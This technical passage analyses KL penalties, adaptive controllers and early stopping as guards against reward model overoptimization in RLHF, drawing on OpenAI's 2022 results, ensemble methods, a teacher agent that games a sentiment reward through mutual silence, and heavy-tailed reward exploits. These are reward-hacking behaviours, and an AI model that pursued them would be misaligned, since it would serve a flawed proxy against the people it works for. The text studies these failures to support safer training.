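| 53 | 0.41 | 1.32 | 1.14 | −0.13 |
| 78 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.12 |
| 90 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.17 |

Every run starts at a KL of zero, and because this is below the target, the rule lowers β by 2% per update. β starts at the correct value, 0.5, but has fallen to 0.28 by the time the policy reaches the target. The KL keeps rising to 1.32 nats, 65% over the target, while β recovers. The penalty then outweighs the reward and the KL falls back below the target. The swings shrink until β settles at 0.5. If β had been fixed at 0.5, the KL would never have passed the target of 0.80 nats. Control engineers call this kind of overshoot windup. Smaller policy steps would make it worse, because β would have more updates in which to fall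 before the policy reached the target. Starting β higher would delay the policy's arrival but wouldn't remove the cause.

A run that halts at 0.80 nats would stop at update 32. If it checks the KL after every update, it could exceed the limit by at most one update's movement, but it could not bring the KL back down. The controller's overshoot matters most when someone stops a controlled run early or picks a checkpoint from the middle of it. Two checkpoints from the same run can differ by a factor of two in KL despite having the same target, as updates 53 and 90 do here. Anyone who needs the chosen policy to be within the budget has to measure that policy's KL.

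The controller also lets training continue at the KL target, whereas early stopping ends it. In the mock-sentiment test, longer training raised the reward at a given KL, but people may not prefer the result. In the three-response example with C as an exploit, the converged policy had a higher proxy reward than the halted ordinary-gradient run at the same KL, but a much lower gold reward. The policy can therefore keep changing, and overoptimization can continue, while KL stays steady, so one still has to decide when to end a run that uses a controller.

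### The controller and the Lagrange multiplier

The constrained problem from the three-response example has its own rule for β, which is to move the multiplier in proportion to the violation of the constraint:

new β = max( 0, β + α·(KL − δ) )

where α is a step size and δ the budget. As long as the KL is within 20% of the target, the 2019 controller makes the same change with α = 0.1·β/δ. Both rules come to rest only where the KL equals the budget.

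The gradient rule adds a fixed amount to β per nat of violation, so its α has to suit the scale of the rewards. If every score is ten times larger, the right β is also ten times larger, and the same α takes far longer to reach it. The 2019 rule changes β by a percentage, so a tenfold correction takes about 116 updates at the maximum rate, whatever the units. If KL stays within the budget without a penalty, the gradient rule removes the penalty altogether, while the 2019 rule keeps shrinking β by up to 2% per update but never brings it to zero.

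Chen and colleagues use a close relative of the 2019 rule in ARES, their method for image-and-text reasoning. They describe it as stochastic dual ascent and state that it converges to the optimal multiplier under standard conditions on the step size. Those conditions require steps that shrink over time, but the 2019 rule uses a constant factor of 0.1, so with noisy estimates the KL under such a controller keeps fluctuating around its target.

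The convergence argument also assumes that one can choose the response probabilities directly. In the earlier example, the network could reach only three policies, at 0, 1 and 2 nats, and no penalty selected the middle one. A controller with a target of 1 nat would lower β until the policy jumped to 2 nats, then raise β until it jumped back to 0, and repeat. Its average KL would be near the target, but it would never settle on the policy at 1 nat. A run stopped early could return that policy if training passed through it.

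### The controller in PyTorch

The 2019 rule is now available in PyTorch's TorchRL reinforcement learning library as the class *AdaptiveKLController*, which cites Ziegler and colleagues and links to their code. The user supplies a starting coefficient, a KL target, and a horizon that sets how quickly the coefficient changes. None of the three has a default, so the library doesn't provide a recommended KL target in nats. The class's input should be the KL between the newest policy and the initial one, not the "approx_kl" that PPO programs log.

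### KL targets in work from 2025 and 2026

ARES sets a separate KL target and penalty coefficient for each of three levels of difficulty. The policy answers each training problem eight times, and the problem counts as easy if at least six answers are correct, hard if at most two are, and medium otherwise. Each coefficient rises or falls with the relative error, as in the 2019 experiments. Chen and colleagues keep the coefficient between a minimum and a maximum, whereas Ziegler and colleagues limited the error. A minimum would have reduced the overshoot in the example above, because β could not have fallen so far.

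The controller leaves tokens out of its KL measurement in stretches where the model stays uncertain, and the penalty there is weaker. The KL it holds at the target is therefore only part of the policy's total movement. That KL is also an average over tokens, although the derivation in the same paper sets a budget for the whole response. The difference is large for a model that writes thousands of tokens per answer. The trained model's answers to the olympiad problems in the evaluation grew from about 10,300 to 12,900 tokens.

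Chen and colleagues call the KL limit a "thinking budget" and prove that it restricts how much the average response length can change. One of their bounds is M·√(2·KL), where M is the longest response allowed. This equals M at 0.5 nats per response, so the bound is uninformative at that budget or any larger one. Their other bound depends on how the reference policy's response lengths are distributed and may be tighter. The accuracy gains in the experiments don't show how useful the controller is, because the main description of the method includes only the weaker penalty on uncertain stretches and the controller appears in the appendix.

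Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, reach a chosen KL without a controller. Their method aims to make safety training survive later fine-tuning for other purposes by giving extra weight to the policy's lowest-scoring responses. To compare it fairly with GRPO on models from the Mistral and Qwen families, they tuned β for each model until the KL from the reference policy ended near 0.1 nats per token. Ziegler and colleagues targeted a KL in 2019 for the same reason, that policies at different distances are hard to compare, but they adjusted β during the run. Keeping β constant within each run avoids windup but requires several complete runs per setting. For a 500-token response, 0.1 nats per token comes to 50 nats, five times the 2019 sentiment target, though spread over about twenty times as many tokens.

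Sabbaghi and colleagues kept the KL low enough that the policy's entropy and its helpfulness score on harmless prompts did not suffer. Within that range, models trained with a smaller β, and therefore a larger KL, had higher safety rewards after later fine-tuning. They explain that a tight limit leaves the optimizer too few policies to search for one whose reward is stable. The safety reward is the score they trained on, so the result doesn't show whether the looser limit also allowed more overoptimization.

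The same paper reports that helpfulness scores collapsed when later fine-tuning moved a model more than 0.3 nats per token in KL from its safety-trained version. This figure is separate from the training target, though the two are easy to confuse. For their mathematics runs, where an automatic check of the final answer supplied most of the reward, Sabbaghi and colleagues used a fixed β of 0.0001 for every model instead of matching KL values.

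## OpenAI's 2022 experiments: penalized runs compared with stopped runs

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) compared penalized runs with unpenalized runs stopped at the same KL, using OpenAI models from the GPT-3 family. The 2019 experiments had held policies near a chosen KL but had not made this comparison. At a given KL, the penalty raised proxy reward but made no measurable difference to gold reward.

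### A large reward model in place of the labelers

Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgment. This "gold" model came from InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following version of GPT-3. For each pair of responses to the same prompt, the response with the higher gold score counted as preferred. The team generated 100,000 synthetic comparisons this way and held out 10% to measure the loss of the proxy reward models.

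The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. PPO trained a policy, usually with 1.2 billion parameters, on a proxy's scores. The gold model also scored the policy's responses, but those scores were not used to train it. After the experiments, the team shifted all scores so that the initial policy averaged 0 and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1. A gold reward of 0.5 is an improvement of half a standard deviation.

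### Gold and proxy reward at the same KL

In the penalty comparison, the policy and the proxy both had 1.2 billion parameters, and only the penalty coefficient β varied. An unpenalized run passes through a range of KL values, and its policy at each value is the one early stopping would return, so the comparison needed no separate stopped runs.

Without a penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. With the larger penalties, KL rose and then levelled off, as did gold reward. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against KL, the curves for different penalties overlapped, so β affected gold reward only by determining where on the shared curve a run settled. They describe this as akin to early stopping. A badly chosen β therefore lowers gold reward in the same way as a badly chosen stopping point, because a weak penalty can let the run settle past the peak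 and a strong one can hold it short of the peak.

At a given KL, the penalized runs had higher proxy reward than the stopped runs, so the gap between proxy and gold reward was wider. Gao and colleagues gave this as their reason for setting the penalty to zero in all their other reinforcement learning experiments.

The wider gap between proxy and gold reward matters when a run is stopped at a chosen proxy reward. A penalized run reaches that reward at a smaller KL than an unpenalized one, so it has less gold reward at that point before the gold peak and more well past it. A proxy threshold that worked for unpenalized runs could be wrong for penalized ones.

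### Why the two policies must differ

Two policies with the same response probabilities would have the same average proxy reward on the same prompts. At equal KL, the penalized and stopped policies had different average proxy rewards, so they were different policies, even though the gold model gave them equal scores on average.

The three-response example can produce such a tie. At 0.80 nats, the tilted policy has a proxy reward of 0.91 and the stopped ordinary-gradient policy has 0.80. If people rate response C at about 1.4 instead of 2, both policies have a gold reward of 0.79, although the tilted policy gives response C 20% of the time and the stopped policy only 1%. This tie is a coincidence at one KL value. The gold curves in the OpenAI experiment overlapped over a range of KL values, which is harder to attribute to coincidence, and the paper does not explain the overlap.

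If a penalized run has converged to the tilted policy, the difference in proxy reward equals β times the stopped policy's KL from the tilted one, so it also shows how different the two policies are without requiring a gold reward. In the example, a shortfall of 0.11 at β = 0.5 means that the stopped policy is 0.22 nats from the tilted one.

The penalized and unpenalized runs also had separate proxy curves, which looks more like the ordinary-gradient case. PPO was therefore not behaving like the tabular natural gradient, which follows the same path with or without a penalty.

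Simple noise in the reward model would not explain the result either. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed, and training favours responses only according to their proxy scores. Each extra point of proxy reward then brings a fixed fraction of a point of gold reward:

Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

With equal variances, the fraction is one half, so a penalized run with 0.2 more proxy reward would have 0.1 more gold reward. Gao and colleagues call this regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They found no measurable gain in gold reward, so the extra proxy reward either came mostly from other kinds of error or was too small for its gold share to be detected. This kind of noise also cannot make gold reward fall while proxy reward rises. Gao and colleagues attribute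 that fall mainly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data, such as very long answers scored by a model that learned to associate length with quality.

Elsewhere in the paper, Gao and colleagues rely on a stronger equivalence between penalized and unpenalized runs than their curves support. To explain why a 6-billion-parameter policy overoptimized no more than a smaller one, they suggest the Bayesian account of Korbak and colleagues, in which the optimal policy under a KL penalty is a posterior distribution. That account concerns runs with different penalties, but they apply it to unpenalized runs because they consider the two equivalent in their setting. Since a posterior is a particular policy, this requires both kinds of run to produce the same policy, and the proxy curves imply that they did not.

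The difference also matters when RL is used to condition a model. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn et al., 2023) treats a pretrained language model as a predictor of text, and counts RL with a KL penalty as one way to condition it, like prompting. Stopping a run early also regularizes the policy by limiting how far it moves, but a stopped policy with the same gold reward as a penalized one may still be a different conditional distribution.

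### The forum discussion of the extra steps

One reader of Leo Gao's Alignment Forum summary of the work drew the same inference about the policies and predicted that the equivalence would break down with better reward models. The reader reasoned that a large proxy trained on plenty of data would closely approximate the gold model, so more proxy reward at a given KL should also mean more gold reward.

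Gao replied that he had no great answer. He guessed that runs with a higher penalty take many more steps to reach the same KL, and that the extra steps "do something weird". He suggested that the extra steps might exploit the reward model further, in which case the proxy advantage would disappear once reward models were good enough.

The tabular natural gradient shows roughly how many extra steps a penalty can require. With β = 0.5, a penalized run takes 2 units of training time to reach 0.26 nats, while an unpenalized run takes 1.26. The ratio of these times grows without limit as the penalized run approaches its resting point.

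One could test the two predictions by repeating the penalty comparison with better and better proxies. The penalized gold curves should rise above the unpenalized one if the reader is right, and the proxy curves should merge if Gao's guess is right. OpenAI's 2019 sentiment test gives some support to the reader's prediction. OpenAI trained the policies directly on the review classifier that also served as the standard, so there was no reward model error to exploit, and longer training still raised the reward available at a given KL. The three-response example is also consistent with the reader's prediction, since the tilted policy has the higher gold reward when C is worth 2. But neither case involves a learned reward model, and with a learned reward model the extra steps give the policy more time to find errors.

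Another reader of the leogao post asked whether the team had quantified the equivalence, and how far apart the penalized and stopped policies were in KL. The team replied that it had only observed that the gold curves overlapped, and did not have the distance between the policies to hand. It was also less confident in this result than in the paper's others.

### Hyperparameters, one environment and PPO's own restraint

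The main reason for that lower confidence is sensitivity to hyperparameters. Gao wrote on the forum that the team had some evidence that the overlap can fail to appear with other hyperparameter settings, although it had also seen the overlap in other environments. The paper's experiments all use the InstructGPT environment and mostly default PPO settings. A footnote reports visually similar results with WebGPT, an OpenAI model that answers questions by browsing the web, but does not mention the penalty comparison.

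The runs with β = 0 were also restrained, because PPO's clipping slows the growth of KL from the reference policy. Each pass over the data contained 128 minibatches, so clipping could take effect over many gradient steps. Gao and colleagues do not know why this indirect restraint seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty. A team that takes one gradient step per batch gets no restraint from clipping, so its stopped runs may behave differently from OpenAI's.

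KL is also an imperfect measure for this comparison. Gold reward improvement and overoptimization both occurred at much smaller KL values with best-of-N sampling than with PPO, and Gao and colleagues conclude that KL should not be used to compare the amount of optimization between algorithms. Some changes to a policy add KL without affecting either reward, while a small, targeted change can alter its behaviour substantially. It is debatable whether PPO with a penalty counts as the same algorithm as PPO without one, since the gold curves suggest that it does but the proxy curves suggest that it doesn't.

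The synthetic labels probably make overoptimization look milder than it is with human labels. They contain no random disagreement, and the gold and proxy models share an architecture and may share errors. The 2023 conference version of *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* states that the setup can only give a lower bound on overoptimization and probably underestimates it more as the proxy approaches the gold model in size. The penalty comparison used one of the larger proxies, about a fifth of the gold model's size.

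### The fitted law and its peak

Because gold reward followed a consistent curve in KL, Gao and colleagues could fit a formula to it. With d = √KL, the gold reward of a PPO run is approximately

R(d) = d·(a − b·ln d)

where a and b are constants that depend on the reward model and its data. The peak is where the derivative is zero:

R′(d) = a − b·ln d − b = 0, so d = exp(a/b − 1)

The second derivative, −b/d, is negative for positive b, so this is a maximum. The KL at the peak is exp(2a/b − 2), and the gold reward there is b·exp(a/b − 1). Multiplying the gold scores by a constant changes a and b by the same factor, so the peak stays at the same KL.

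If a = 0.5 and b = 0.2, values chosen only for illustration, the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1) = exp(1.5) = 4.48, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 20 nats.

| KL (nats) | d | Gold reward | Share of the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.24 | 0.76 | 85% |
| 10 | 3.16 | 0.85 | 95% |
| 20 | 4.48 | 0.90 | 100% |
| 40 | 6.32 | 0.83 | 93% |
| 80 | 8.94 | 0.55 | 62% |

Gold reward falls back to its starting level at 148 nats. Stopping at half the best KL loses 5% of the possible gain, and stopping at twice the best KL loses 7%. The loss is 15% at a quarter of the best KL and 38% at four times, so stopping early is safer when the peak is uncertain. These percentages hold for any positive a and b because they depend only on the ratio of the KL to the best KL. Without a penalty, d grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps, so reaching four times the best KL takes only about twice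 as many steps as reaching the best KL.

In the fits, a was nearly the same for every size of reward model, while b fell smoothly as the reward model grew. Lowering b from 0.25 to 0.2 in the example moves the peak from 7.4 to 20 nats, so a KL budget tuned for a small reward model could be much too tight for a larger one. Policy size mattered less, though the team tried only two sizes. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold reward at almost the same KL.

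Best-of-N follows a different formula, R(d) = d·(a − b·d), with its own constants and a peak at d = a/(2b). Gao and colleagues proposed it after seeing data up to about 6 nats, then tested it on new data up to about 10 nats. They tested the PPO formula less strictly, by fitting it to the low-KL part of existing runs and checking the rest, and they had chosen it after experimenting with all of those curves. The PPO formula also has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it cannot be right for very small KL values.

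The formula also predicts the effect of collecting new comparisons and refitting the reward model during training. If a and b stay the same and the distances d from successive rounds add up, gold reward after k equal rounds is d·(a − b·ln d + b·ln k), and the peak moves to d = k·exp(a/b − 1). Two rounds in the worked example would move the peak from 20 to 80 nats and double the peak gold reward to 1.79. Gao and colleagues expect this to fail for large k, because each round then covers a distance too short for the formula to apply.

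### Locating the peak without gold reward

The constants a and b describe the gold curve, so a practitioner who sees only proxy reward cannot calculate the peak. Fitting the formula to proxy reward doesn't help, because proxy reward eventually grew roughly in proportion to d, which corresponds to b near zero. For example, a = 0.5 and b = 0.05 would put the peak at a KL of about 66 million nats. Gao and colleagues could not find a satisfactory formula for the proxy scores.

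The constants from OpenAI's experiments would apply to another run only if its reward model, data and human judgment were related in the same way. Two gold measurements early in a run are enough in principle to estimate the two constants, but the result is sensitive to noise. In the worked example, gold reward is 0.723 at 4 nats and 0.841 at 9 nats. If the second measurement is 0.05 too low, the estimated peak moves to 11 nats, and if it is 0.05 too high, it moves to 51. An error of 0.05 is one standard error for an average over 400 responses with a variance of 1. Stopping at 11 nats would still give 96% of the peak reward, and stopping at 51 would give 85%.

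### Penalties with one reward model and with five

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, rebuilt the experiment with openly available models. Their policy had 1.4 billion parameters, their proxies 7 million to 1.3 billion, and their gold model 7 billion. In some datasets they mislabelled 25% of the comparisons to imitate disagreement between annotators. They reproduced the rise and fall of gold reward and its dependence on the amount of reward model data, but they did not compare penalized and stopped runs at matched KL.

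They then trained five reward models that differed only in their random seeds. One method used the lowest of the five scores as the reward, and another used the average minus a penalty for disagreement. With noisy labels, either method avoided overoptimization when combined with a KL coefficient of 0.01, without notably lowering the gold reward. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which significantly reduced the gold reward at the end of training.

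For a single reward model, the coefficient with the best final gold reward was also 0.01, although it didn't eliminate overoptimization. This fits the OpenAI result. A strong penalty can keep a policy on the rising part of the gold curve, so it never overoptimizes but also never reaches the peak. In the worked example, a run that settles at 5 nats has a gold reward of 0.76, while one that passes the peak and ends at 40 nats has 0.83. A penalty chosen to eliminate overoptimization may therefore do badly on gold reward.

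These results do not show whether a penalty is better than stopping, because the final policies had all trained for 3,000 steps and could have ended at very different KL values. Coste and colleagues also measured distance by half the squared log-ratio, whose average is not the KL. In the three-response example, the tilted and stopped policies both have a KL of 0.80 nats, but this measure gives 1.28 for the tilted policy and 0.94 for the stopped one. Matching the runs on this measure would therefore compare the penalized run at a lower KL than the stopped run.

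Performance with the ensembles stayed stable when training continued to 10,000 steps with noisy labels and a KL coefficient of 0.01. Coste and colleagues conclude that ensembles remove the need for early stopping, but their evidence comes from reward models with 44 million parameters in one environment. An ensemble changes the reward that the policy optimizes, so it can change the gold curve, whereas the penalty in the OpenAI experiment only changed where on the curve a run ended.

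A reward model's held-out loss may also be an unreliable guide to when to stop. Gao and colleagues had hypothesized that reward models with equal held-out loss would resist overoptimization equally well, and found weak evidence that they do. Coste and colleagues found that small differences in held-out loss did not predict which of their individual reward models would be overoptimized. In one best-of-N test, the model with the highest loss was not overoptimized, while others with lower loss were.

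### Later evidence at matched KL

Lambert writes in his textbook that a higher penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL but may take more steps. In these experiments, the penalized runs did need more steps, but their gold reward at a given KL was no higher. The gap between proxy and gold reward, which Gao and colleagues use to measure overoptimization, was wider. The claim about overoptimization could still hold for other hyperparameters, since the OpenAI result was sensitive to them. It would also hold if the reward model's extra score reflected real quality, as when C is worth 2 in the three-response example.

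Work from 2025 compares penalized runs with each other and with new methods, but not with stopped runs. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) varies the KL coefficient for PPO and for its own algorithm, then plots the final reward model score on held-out prompts against KL. The two algorithms had very similar curves on Reddit summaries and on a dialogue dataset. The plot shows reward model scores for the final policies of penalized runs, so it describes the proxy frontier but doesn't show whether stopping gives the same gold reward. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), runs with several KL coefficients overoptimized, while the paper's own method avoided overoptimization even at larger KL values. Gold reward therefore does not depend on KL alone once the training method changes more substantially.

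A direct test would train penalized and unpenalized policies on the same reward model, match them on KL from the reference policy, and report their gold rewards and the KL between the two policies. It would also have to vary the PPO settings, because the 2022 overlap did not appear under all of them. Neither of the 2025 papers does this, and the OpenAI comparison still appears to be the closest.

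*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect little from either a KL penalty or early stopping, since both still maximize a faulty proxy within a KL limit. The paper recommends correcting the reward instead. The OpenAI runs are an example of the problem, because the penalized runs reached a higher proxy reward at each KL with no measurable gain in gold reward. A limit can still be worthwhile when nobody knows how to correct the reward. In the worked example, stopping at 20 nats gives a gold reward of 0.90, while continuing to 148 nats reduces it to zero.

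## A KL budget for the whole response: the 2024 teacher–student experiment

A KL budget limits the total drift over a response, but not where in the response the drift occurs. In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) gave an agent a fixed budget for a whole conversation. The agent used much of it in the first few replies to settle into very unusual behaviour, which it could then continue with almost no additional KL.

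### The set-up and the budget

The reference policy was the base version of Mixtral-8x7B, a language model trained to predict text. The agent wrote a teacher's lines in a chat transcript, and the same base model wrote the student's. After each student reply, a sentiment classifier scored the reply from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive), and the agent received that score as its reward. An episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens. The reward is plausibly related to good teaching, but maximizing it would be undesirable.

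Cohen and colleagues first trained the agent using PPO with a constant KL penalty per token. Once the agent found a high-reward strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty. When they raised the penalty enough to prevent this, the agent never started to learn. They therefore built a KL budget into the policy itself.

For each token, the agent's network outputs an adjustment to the reference model's logits and the fraction of the remaining KL budget to use. The program then uses binary search to find the mixture of the adjusted and reference distributions whose KL from the reference equals that share of the budget. It samples a token from this mixture and deducts the token's log-ratio from the budget. If 16 nats remain and the fraction is 1/16, the mixture has a KL of 1 nat from the reference. If the sampled token has a log-ratio of 2, 14 nats remain. This design applies the limit as the agent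 writes, whereas the adaptive KL controller of 2019 corrects β only after a batch has missed its target.

The budget rose from zero to its final value over the first 3 million of 6 million training steps. Cohen and colleagues trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10 nats, and discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others.

### Mutual silence

The 20-nat agents learned to send empty messages. The student then sent empty replies, and the classifier gave each one a neutral 0.5. This increases the total reward because the reward is summed over replies and the transcript has a fixed length, so shorter exchanges leave room for more replies. With 200 tokens left, five 40-token exchanges score at most 5 points, even if every reply gets the maximum score of 1, while 25 empty 8-token exchanges score 12.5. The 20-nat agents also switched from double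 to single line spacing, which made room for more exchanges.

The 10-nat budget was too small for the change of spacing, and the 10-nat agents did not reliably stay silent, but they used almost all of their budget moving toward silence. When GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts, it rated the untrained base model above the 10-nat agents 85% of the time and above the 20-nat agents 89% of the time. It rated the 10-nat agents above the 20-nat agents in 82% of pairs. These judgments came from a language model rather than people, though few people would approve of a teacher who ignores an apologetic student.

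Cohen and colleagues then retrained the agents on 512-token transcripts with the same total budgets. The share of empty replies stayed about the same at 10 nats and rose at 20 nats, even though the 20-nat budget now averaged 0.04 nats per token instead of 0.08. They conclude that developers should think in terms of total KL.

### What it costs to restrict the policy to an event

Let E be a set of responses, such as all transcripts in which the teacher stays silent, and let p be its probability under the reference policy. The cheapest policy that always produces E keeps the relative probabilities within E and drops everything else:

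π(y) = π_ref(y) / p for y in E, and 0 otherwise

Every response from this policy has a log-ratio of ln(1/p), so the KL is also ln(1/p). A budget of 10 nats is enough for an event that the reference policy produces once in about 22,000 responses (e¹⁰ = 22,026), and 20 nats is enough for one in about 485 million.

The probability of a long event is a product of conditional probabilities, so its cost is a sum over the steps. A language model tends to continue whatever pattern the transcript has established, which makes the later steps cheap. With made-up probabilities for the teacher's empty replies:

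| Empty reply | Probability under the reference, given the earlier ones | Cost (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 in 500 | 6.21 |
| Second | 1 in 10 | 2.30 |
| Third | 1 in 2 | 0.69 |
| Each later one | 0.98 | 0.02 |

The first three replies used 9.2 nats of KL, and the next twenty used 0.4 in total. Doubling the length of the conversation would hardly change the total, so a per-token limit, which allows more total KL in longer conversations, becomes looser for this kind of behaviour as length grows.

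Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 of the conversations in Mixtral's training data has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing. If they are right, an agent within 10 nats of the base model can be more than 10 nats from the people whose text the model imitates. The inference is exact only for an agent that is always silent. Producing an event in a fraction q of responses can cost as little as

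q·ln(q/p) + (1 − q)·ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

which is 4.3 nats for q = 0.5 and p = 1/22,000. The inference is therefore less secure for the 10-nat agents than for an agent that never speaks.

### The same event under a penalty

Suppose responses in E score g points more than all other responses. Under a penalty, adopting E is worthwhile when g is greater than β·(−ln p). At β = 0.5, if −ln p is 10 nats, g must exceed 5 points. The tilted policy shifts gradually toward E as g passes this threshold, producing E about 12% of the time when g is 4 and 88% when g is 6.

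A 10-nat budget allows the same event however small g is, unless the policy can get more reward from the same KL in another way. A penalty rules out exploits that need a large KL for a small gain, but it allows any amount of KL if the gain is large enough.

This explains both failures of the constant penalty. In the example with 200 tokens, five ordinary exchanges with neutral replies earn 2.5 points and silence earns 12.5. If silence adds 10 nats of KL, β must be above 1 for the penalty to outweigh the extra 10 points. But then the penalty also outweighs the benefit of a teaching improvement that gains half a point and adds 1 nat, and early in training such small improvements may be all the agent can find.

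A run stopped when its average KL reaches 10 nats could also produce a silent teacher, if the teacher had learned that strategy by then. Cohen and colleagues did not include stopped runs, so their experiment does not show whether a teacher would learn it within 10 nats under ordinary training.

### Why simple behaviour can be cheap

Training a model to imitate people keeps KL(people ‖ imitator) small, and a KL budget keeps KL(policy ‖ imitator) small, but neither limits KL(policy ‖ people). Suppose people never take a certain action and the imitator takes it 1% of the time. Then KL(people ‖ imitator) is 0.01 nats, and if the policy is identical to the imitator, KL(policy ‖ imitator) is zero. But KL(policy ‖ people) is infinite, because the policy sometimes takes an action that people never take.

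The main theorem of Cohen and colleagues concerns an ideal imitator, Solomonoff induction. It averages the predictions of all possible programs, giving more weight to programs that are short and that have predicted the data well. Each extra bit of length halves a program's initial weight. An added instruction can make any program in the mixture behave as before until some event happens, then pursue reward. Before the event, the altered program makes the same predictions as the original, so the data don't lower its weight relative to the original's. If the instruction adds Δ bits, the altered program has at least 2^(−Δ) of the original's weight. A policy can therefore imitate people until the event, adding no KL divergence, and then switch to near-optimal pursuit of reward, adding at most Δ·ln 2 nats.

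More data barely helps, because the altered program depends on an event that is both new and simple to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that, as data accumulates, the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

The theorem's relevance depends on the size of Δ. A budget of 20 nats is about 29 bits, or less than four bytes, but the added instruction has to specify the event, the reward and a search for a good policy. The theorem is therefore not very informative about budgets as small as those in the experiment. It is more informative about an agent whose total KL reaches hundreds or thousands of nats over a long period. The experiment supports the claim that simple behaviour can require little KL. As Cohen and colleagues acknowledge, it does not test the claim that near-optimal policies are simple, because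 silence would be simple whatever the reward.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* also proposes another reference policy, which gives each action the lowest probability assigned to it by any sufficiently plausible model of the people being imitated, and asks a person for help with the remaining probability. If the true model is among the plausible ones, any policy within b nats of this reference is also within b nats of the people's actual behavior. Nobody yet has a practical way to build it. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, one reader objected that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do what people cannot do themselves. Another suggested requiring that outputs also look normal in summary, which might catch a teacher whose silences each look normal on their own.

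### Heavy-tailed errors

The agents needed a KL of several nats to stay silent. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that some exploits need almost no KL. They write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the gold reward and X is the reward model's error. U is heavy-tailed under the reference policy if P(U > t) falls more slowly than any exponential, meaning that e^(st)·P(U > t) goes to infinity with t for every s > 0. If U is heavy-tailed with a finite mean, then for any reward M and any ε > 0, some policy has an average proxy reward above M and a KL below ε.

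The proof uses the event calculation. Take all responses that score above t and raise their total probability to c/t. Because each scores more than t, they add about c or more to the average reward. With c = 10:

| P(U > t) under the reference | t | New probability of a score above t | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/t³ (heavy tail) | 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 |
| 1/t³ (heavy tail) | 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 |
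| e^(−t) (light tail) | 1,000 | 1% | 9.9 |
| e^(−t) (light tail) | 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 10.0 |

As t rises, the KL divergence shrinks toward zero with the heavy tail but stays near 10 nats with the light tail. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if V is light-tailed, its average approaches the reference policy's average as the KL goes to zero. Together, the two results show that proxy reward can grow without limit while gold reward doesn't improve. Neither result assumes that X and V are independent.

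The KL penalty for the policy in the second row would be close to zero, and a rule that stops training when KL reaches even 0.01 nats would not end the run. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a forum post about the theorem, adds that such a policy is hard to detect because it matches the reference policy nearly all the time.

The theorem proves that these policies exist but doesn't show that training finds them. A response set with a reference probability of 1/t³ = 10⁻¹⁸ would in practice never appear in PPO's samples unless training raised its probability indirectly. Kwa and colleagues think reward and KL are more likely to both keep growing under a plain penalty, which might let gold reward grow too. They are more pessimistic about a fixed budget or a controller with a KL target. They argue informally that a policy at a fixed KL can make its exploits more extreme only by making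 them rarer or by letting the quality of its other responses fall. When the proxy reward is already huge, lower quality reduces it less than rarer exploits would.

### Whether real reward models have heavy tails

Kwa and colleagues measured the scores of two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other called Starling 7B-alpha. Pythia's scores on random token sequences looked roughly normal, as did Starling's scores on 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model. Starling's scores on 30,000 random sequences were ambiguous.

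Since sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling scores highly. The best one was so improbable under the Llama model that using it in 1% of responses would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. The exploit in the theorem gains far more reward with far less KL divergence. However, the search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences, and light-tailed scores suggest but don't prove that the errors are light-tailed.

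Light tails alone do not prevent overoptimization. Kwa and colleagues prove that gold reward grows without limit as the penalty weakens if V and X are independent and light-tailed and V is unbounded. But gold reward fell in OpenAI's 2022 experiments, and Kwa and colleagues think this is most likely because errors depend on quality. In one of their examples, the reward model errs only on responses whose gold reward is between −1 and 1. If those errors are large enough, nearly all the highest-scoring responses are in this range, and selecting for even higher scores cannot push the gold reward above 1.

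One reader of *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* disputed that errors have heavier tails than gold reward, expecting both to be extremely heavy-tailed, and argued that one can predict almost nothing without independence. According to the forum post, heavy tails should occur mainly in open-ended tasks with real-world outcomes, such as making money. It suggests bounding the reward or capping how much more probable any action can become.

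*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces KL with Rényi divergence, which gives more weight to large probability ratios. The order-2 Rényi divergence is the logarithm of the policy's average ratio π/π_ref, whereas KL is the average of the logarithm. The policy in the table's second row has a KL of 0.0003 nats and an order-2 Rényi divergence of 18.4. Zhang and colleagues prove that a Rényi budget limits the gain in proxy reward when the tail falls at least as fast as exp(−t^θ), up to constants, for some θ between 0 and 1. This covers many heavy tails, but not the 1/t³ tail in the table. In their experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and with token sequences that attack the reward model, higher-order Rényi penalties kept proxy and gold reward closer together than KL did.

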